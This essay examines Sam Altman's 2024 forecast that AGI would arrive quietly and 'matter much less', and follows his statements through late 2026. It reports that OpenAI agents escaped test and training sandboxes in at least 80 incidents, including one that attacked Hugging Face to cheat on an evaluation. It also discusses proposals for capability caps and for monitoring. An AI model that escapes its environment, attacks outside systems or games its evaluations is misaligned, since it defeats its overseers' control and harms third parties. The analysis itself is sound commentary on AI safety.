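The main problem with this explanation is that OpenAI needed to raise enormous sums, and companies raising money usually gain from making large claims. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, Altman said that AGI would be "the most important technological development in human history", according to GeekWire. In October 2024 OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round, and it expected its annual computing costs to grow about sevenfold by 2029. With those costs ahead, it was strange for Altman to tell a business audience that AGI "will matter much less".

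Altman may have been balancing an exciting claim for investors with a calming one for regulators. At DealBook he said AGI would come sooner than people think and matter less. This explanation is hard to test because it fits both large claims and small ones. It also doesn't account for the alarming things he said in the same year, such as his remark that the road to AGI should be "a giant power struggle", which a disciplined campaign to reassure people would have left out.

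### Meaning less by "AGI"

If Altman had come to use "AGI" for a weaker system, he would expect AGI to change the world less simply because the definition had changed. For example, if he once meant a machine that could run a company and later meant one that could do many office tasks about as well as the staff, the second would change the world less, even if his view of what each could do had stayed the same.

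This explanation accounts for both halves of what he said at DealBook, because a lower bar is easier to reach and reaching it matters less. Slow adoption explains only why AGI would matter less. A lower bar would also lead us to expect him to keep predicting enormous effects from something beyond AGI, and he did, calling it superintelligence. His comment at Davos that AGI would do "parts" of jobs also suggests a lower bar.

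Some evidence counts against the Microsoft contract explanation. Altman did not announce a new definition in 2024, and he had already separated AGI from superintelligence in February 2023. The 2019 contract used the demanding definition from the Charter, and Willison quotes a joint statement from February 2026 in which OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition "remains the same". The companies had reportedly added a profit test in 2023, so the contract's definition may have been getting stricter while Altman was using the term more loosely.

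The idea that Altman came to use "AGI" more loosely also doesn't explain why he would. He could have done it to help OpenAI with Microsoft or to calm the public, but he could equally have done it without noticing. In 2015 AGI was hypothetical, and it was easy to attribute every dramatic effect to it. By 2024 OpenAI was selling systems that could already do some of what people had once expected of AGI, and the next few models probably seemed more like better products than a new kind of being.

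### Learning from GPT-4

Altman may also have meant what he said. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and many people reacted as though their jobs were about to disappear. Ten months later, when he arrived in Davos, most people were still doing the same work in much the same way. After watching this from inside OpenAI, Altman could reasonably have concluded that he had overestimated how fast a capable system changes things.

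If this explanation is right, we would expect Altman to have given reasons drawn from experience and made the same forecast to different audiences. He mostly did. He admitted at Davos that the claim would once have made no sense to him, and he repeated versions of it at Stanford, on 20VC and at DealBook. He also kept adding that change would be larger later on. Saying so doesn't help to calm people or negotiate with Microsoft, but someone describing what he actually expected would include it.

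GPT-4 is weak evidence about AGI, however. It needed people to check its work, and it couldn't carry out long tasks by itself or take over a whole job. A machine that could do most paid work would remove many of the obstacles that limited GPT-4's effects. The lack of disruption in the year after GPT-4 supports a forecast that the next model or two would also cause little disruption. Altman extended that forecast to AGI, which is a different kind of system, so he may have been wrong even if he was sincere.

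Altman's honesty has also been questioned, which is a reason not to rely on his word alone. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified about a report he had prepared for the board before it fired Altman in 2023, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever later voted to reinstate Altman, but told the court he did so because he feared the firing would destroy OpenAI. His accusation was about how Altman ran the company and was not directly about Altman's forecasts.

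Private messages from 2024 in which Altman discussed AGI's likely effects would be better evidence than any of this, but the exchanges with Microsoft that GeekWire describes are about computing deals, ChatGPT subscriptions and seats on OpenAI's board. On the public evidence, the most likely explanation is that Altman was struck by how little GPT-4 had disrupted and had also begun to use "AGI" for something closer to the systems OpenAI was about to build. The contract and the pending restructuring then gave him little reason to correct anyone who found the new message reassuring.

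## What he has said since, and how the prediction has held up

In June 2025 Altman extended his calm forecast from AGI to superintelligence. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his blog, that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He added that so far this was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". The singularity in the title is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow or predict the change.

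Altman expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, but that abundant intelligence and energy would make the decade wildly different from any earlier time. He could be right about both, but the first prediction is almost impossible to refute, since people went on loving their families through the industrial revolution and two world wars.

He also made firmer predictions. He thought systems that could find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He said "whole classes of jobs" would go away, which is harsher than anything he said at Davos. He described the way AI was already speeding up AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

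His reason for staying calm was that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". If capability doubles every year, it goes from 1 to 32 over the next five years, a gain of 31. Over the previous five it went from 1/32 to 1, a gain of about 0.97. At any point, the next five years bring 32 times the gain of the last five, which explains why forecasts sound wilder than the past felt. It doesn't show that people will cope with the next five years as well as they did with the last five, because they will have far more to absorb.

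In August 2025 Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", because people and companies define it differently. That makes his 2024 forecast about AGI harder to check. He also sounded worried at times in 2025. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes him telling the podcaster Theo Von that "no one knows what happens next".

### The August 2026 admission

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on an internal evaluation. That weekend the Relentless podcast released an interview in which Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" and predicted that superintelligence would be hugely positive. For *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also spoke to Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group,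 who disagreed, pointing out that the agents were pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

A month later, on 23 August, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he had been wrong. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reports that when GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected much more disruption very quickly, with the software business "up for grabs right away". But he found that "the economy just has so much inertia", as people kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) adds that he was grateful for this, because it would make the transition smoother and slower.

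Altman was admitting that he had misjudged the speed of adoption, not what AI could do. His account supports the idea that GPT-4's quiet first year changed his mind, though he gave it three years later.

Altman used himself as an example. Huxiu's *奥特曼：AI仍未到“iPhone时刻”，经济惯性让技术适应慢于预期* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview, reports that he still copies and pastes by hand and works through his email the old way, even though OpenAI's agent Codex could do much of it. He partly blamed the product. He thought AI had all the technical pieces but still lacked an "iPhone moment", when a new design makes people give up the old way of doing things.

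He also told Senra that OpenAI had built something most people in 2015 would have considered very close to AGI. Since the world hadn't ended, he thought people should revise their forecasts. That is a fair criticism of anyone who predicted that a system like today's would be fatal. But most of the fear, including Altman's own in 2015, was about machines far more capable than people. He conceded that things would get harder from here.

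Altman then complained that many people building AI talk about a 25% chance of destroying the world, or half of all jobs disappearing within a year, and race to build it anyway. He thought the industry had done a poor job of explaining the benefits. His complaint also applies to him, since he signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and kept building it.

The press was mostly unsympathetic. Jez Corden of Windows Central wrote that Altman had effectively blamed "those pesky humans" for not adopting his products, and portrayed OpenAI as dependent on investors' faith. This leaves out Altman's view that inertia is "probably a good feature of human society", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026). TechSpot called his explanation debatable and doubted that a better sales pitch would persuade people who distrust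 technology executives. It also cited a survey in which about 49% of US adults used AI chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. With that many people trying AI, stubbornness can't be the main reason that workplaces change slowly.

### The call for limits

Altman sounded more worried within two weeks. In an interview published on 3 September (Allen 2026, *Axios interview*), he said the next models would be "sobering for everybody" and that progress on alignment and safety would probably set OpenAI's pace from then on. But he added, "I don't want to go too doomer here", because things had gone better than people expected.

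Others were already discussing a cap on intelligence. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) describes an emerging push for one at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley in early October. Newton thinks the mood there was so urgent partly because of the fallout from the Hugging Face break-in.

On 18 November Altman told the New York Times that control over the future could pass to AI by accident or by design. He and Greg Brockman agreed that handing over control would be a "terrible idea", but differed on the risks and remedies, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He was probably speaking at the DealBook Summit, where he appeared that day. Almost two years earlier, he had said at the same event that AGI would matter much less than people think.

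He and Brockman published their proposal on 30 November. They wanted AI labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to loosen those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin reports that a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

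They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common metric. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words. Better models score lower, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

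Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked the essay: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The joke is a little unfair, because OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and a lab that stops alone may fall behind. But Altman could have named a limit for OpenAI and didn't. The same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

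In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate on measurement but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Brock (2026) objects on more basic grounds in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, arguing that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. If he is right, "how much smarter than people" has no exact meaning. A cap could still be useful if the score roughly tracked danger, just as a speed limit is useful even though speed is only one cause of crashes.

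On 6 December the a16z podcast released an interview in which Altman said we are "on the eve of the singularity". He had said in July that we were already in it, so he uses the word loosely. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he was not very confident that people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without something going wrong. Limiting how fast and how far RSI goes now seemed more important to him than letting everybody use new models before labs use them for automated research. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he called himself a natural-born accelerationist and backed the limits with regret. He still expected people to become much better off, and he didn't think the limits had to last forever, because people would get smarter too.

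### How far the alarm contradicts the 2024 claim

Altman's warnings in late 2026 were mainly about superintelligence and full recursive self-improvement. In 2024 he had said that AGI would arrive quietly and that many of the dangers would come afterwards, so he hasn't reversed himself on this point.

The timing fits his prediction less well. In 2024 he described a "long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence. In August 2026 he told customers that he expected OpenAI's new Astra model to invent things that matter, which he called "a very AGI-like thing". Three months later he asked labs to agree on limits for superintelligence. He may just want the rules in place early, but if he believes we are on the eve of the singularity, he can't think much of the continuation is left.

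He has changed his tone more since *The Gentle Singularity* than since DealBook. In 2025 he thought living through the singularity would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He said labs had to solve alignment, but he treated gradual progress as a reason for calm. By December 2026 he no longer trusted gradual progress to keep people in control.

### The forecast in four parts

In 2024 Altman predicted that AGI would come early, that daily life would go on, that jobs would change little at first, and that many serious safety problems would come later. Judging most of these predictions requires deciding whether AGI has arrived. In *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, says he thinks society may already have crossed the threshold without fully recognising it. Today's systems probably fall short of the stricter standard in OpenAI's Charter,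 because a lot of economically valuable work is physical. Low unemployment doesn't show that AGI hasn't arrived, because the Charter defines AGI by what systems can do, not by how many employers use them.

Daily life has mostly gone on, even as AI has made historic discoveries. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), and computers have checked every step. Landymore says the proof threw mathematics into disarray, but it didn't change most people's routines. Still, if today's systems are what Altman had in mind, he was wrong to predict at Davos that the world would "freak out for two weeks", because people at The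 Curve were still arguing about the July break-in more than two months later.

Employment has also held up. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in an economy with roughly 160 million jobs. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

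The layoff count is only a rough guide, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count misses people whom employers never hired. But two studies from early 2026 also found small effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom et al., 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study for Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but did find tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations. Both studies came out before the strongest models of 2026.

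These figures measure only how many people have jobs, but Altman's Davos prediction also covered how much jobs would change. He had given up part of that prediction by June 2025, when he wrote that "writing computer code will never be the same".

His forecast has held up worst on safety. In 2023 he wanted models tested for dangers including escape onto outside computers. In 2026 OpenAI's agents repeatedly escaped the environments where the company was testing or training them. EconoTimes reports that, after at least 80 incidents, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a court to make OpenAI prevent such escapes. Sanders reports that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, though US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

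If today's systems are not AGI, these problems came before it, which counts even more against a forecast that they would come after. Altman could reply that he never said all the concerns would come later, and that nothing so far resembles the extinction he feared in 2015.

| Part of the 2024 forecast | If today's systems are AGI | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| AGI comes early | Right | Undecided, but his suggestion of 2025 was too early |
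| Daily life goes on | Right so far | Untested |
| Jobs change little at first | Mostly right on employment, wrong on programming | Untested |
| Serious safety problems come later | Wrong about escapes and hacking, undecided about catastrophe | Wrong about escapes and hacking, undecided about catastrophe |

### The independent case for slow change

Altman runs an AI company, but two frequent critics of such companies, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also argue that AI will change the economy slowly. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes a more careful case than his. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades.

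Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the adoption of those products, and the slower reorganisation of work around them. Faster invention doesn't remove the delays in the later stages. Factories, for example, gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electricity, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

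They don't think the arrival of AGI would shorten this process. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) they argued that no capability threshold will produce sudden effects. That September they restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stressing that many causal steps lie between a more capable model and a changed society. Their argument supports Altman's expectation of a quiet start, but not his suggestion that a lot might change after a couple of years.

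In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) sets out the opposing view that AI will soon automate most AI development, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. He points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale, and he thinks the people who hold this view are right about the direction. Someone could agree with him and still expect the changes to take much longer.

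The events of 2026 suggest that diffusion is slow mainly where many people have to change how they work. Mathematicians only had to check the Riemann proof, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need anyone to adopt them. AI labs don't have to wait for customers either, so evidence that the economy changes slowly doesn't refute Altman's worry about recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a proof or a break-in falls far short of transforming the economy.

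Competition could shorten such delays. On the a16z podcast, Altman pointed to startups in which two or three founders direct a huge number of AI agents. If such startups take business from established firms, the economy could change quickly even if most of those firms are slow to adopt AI.
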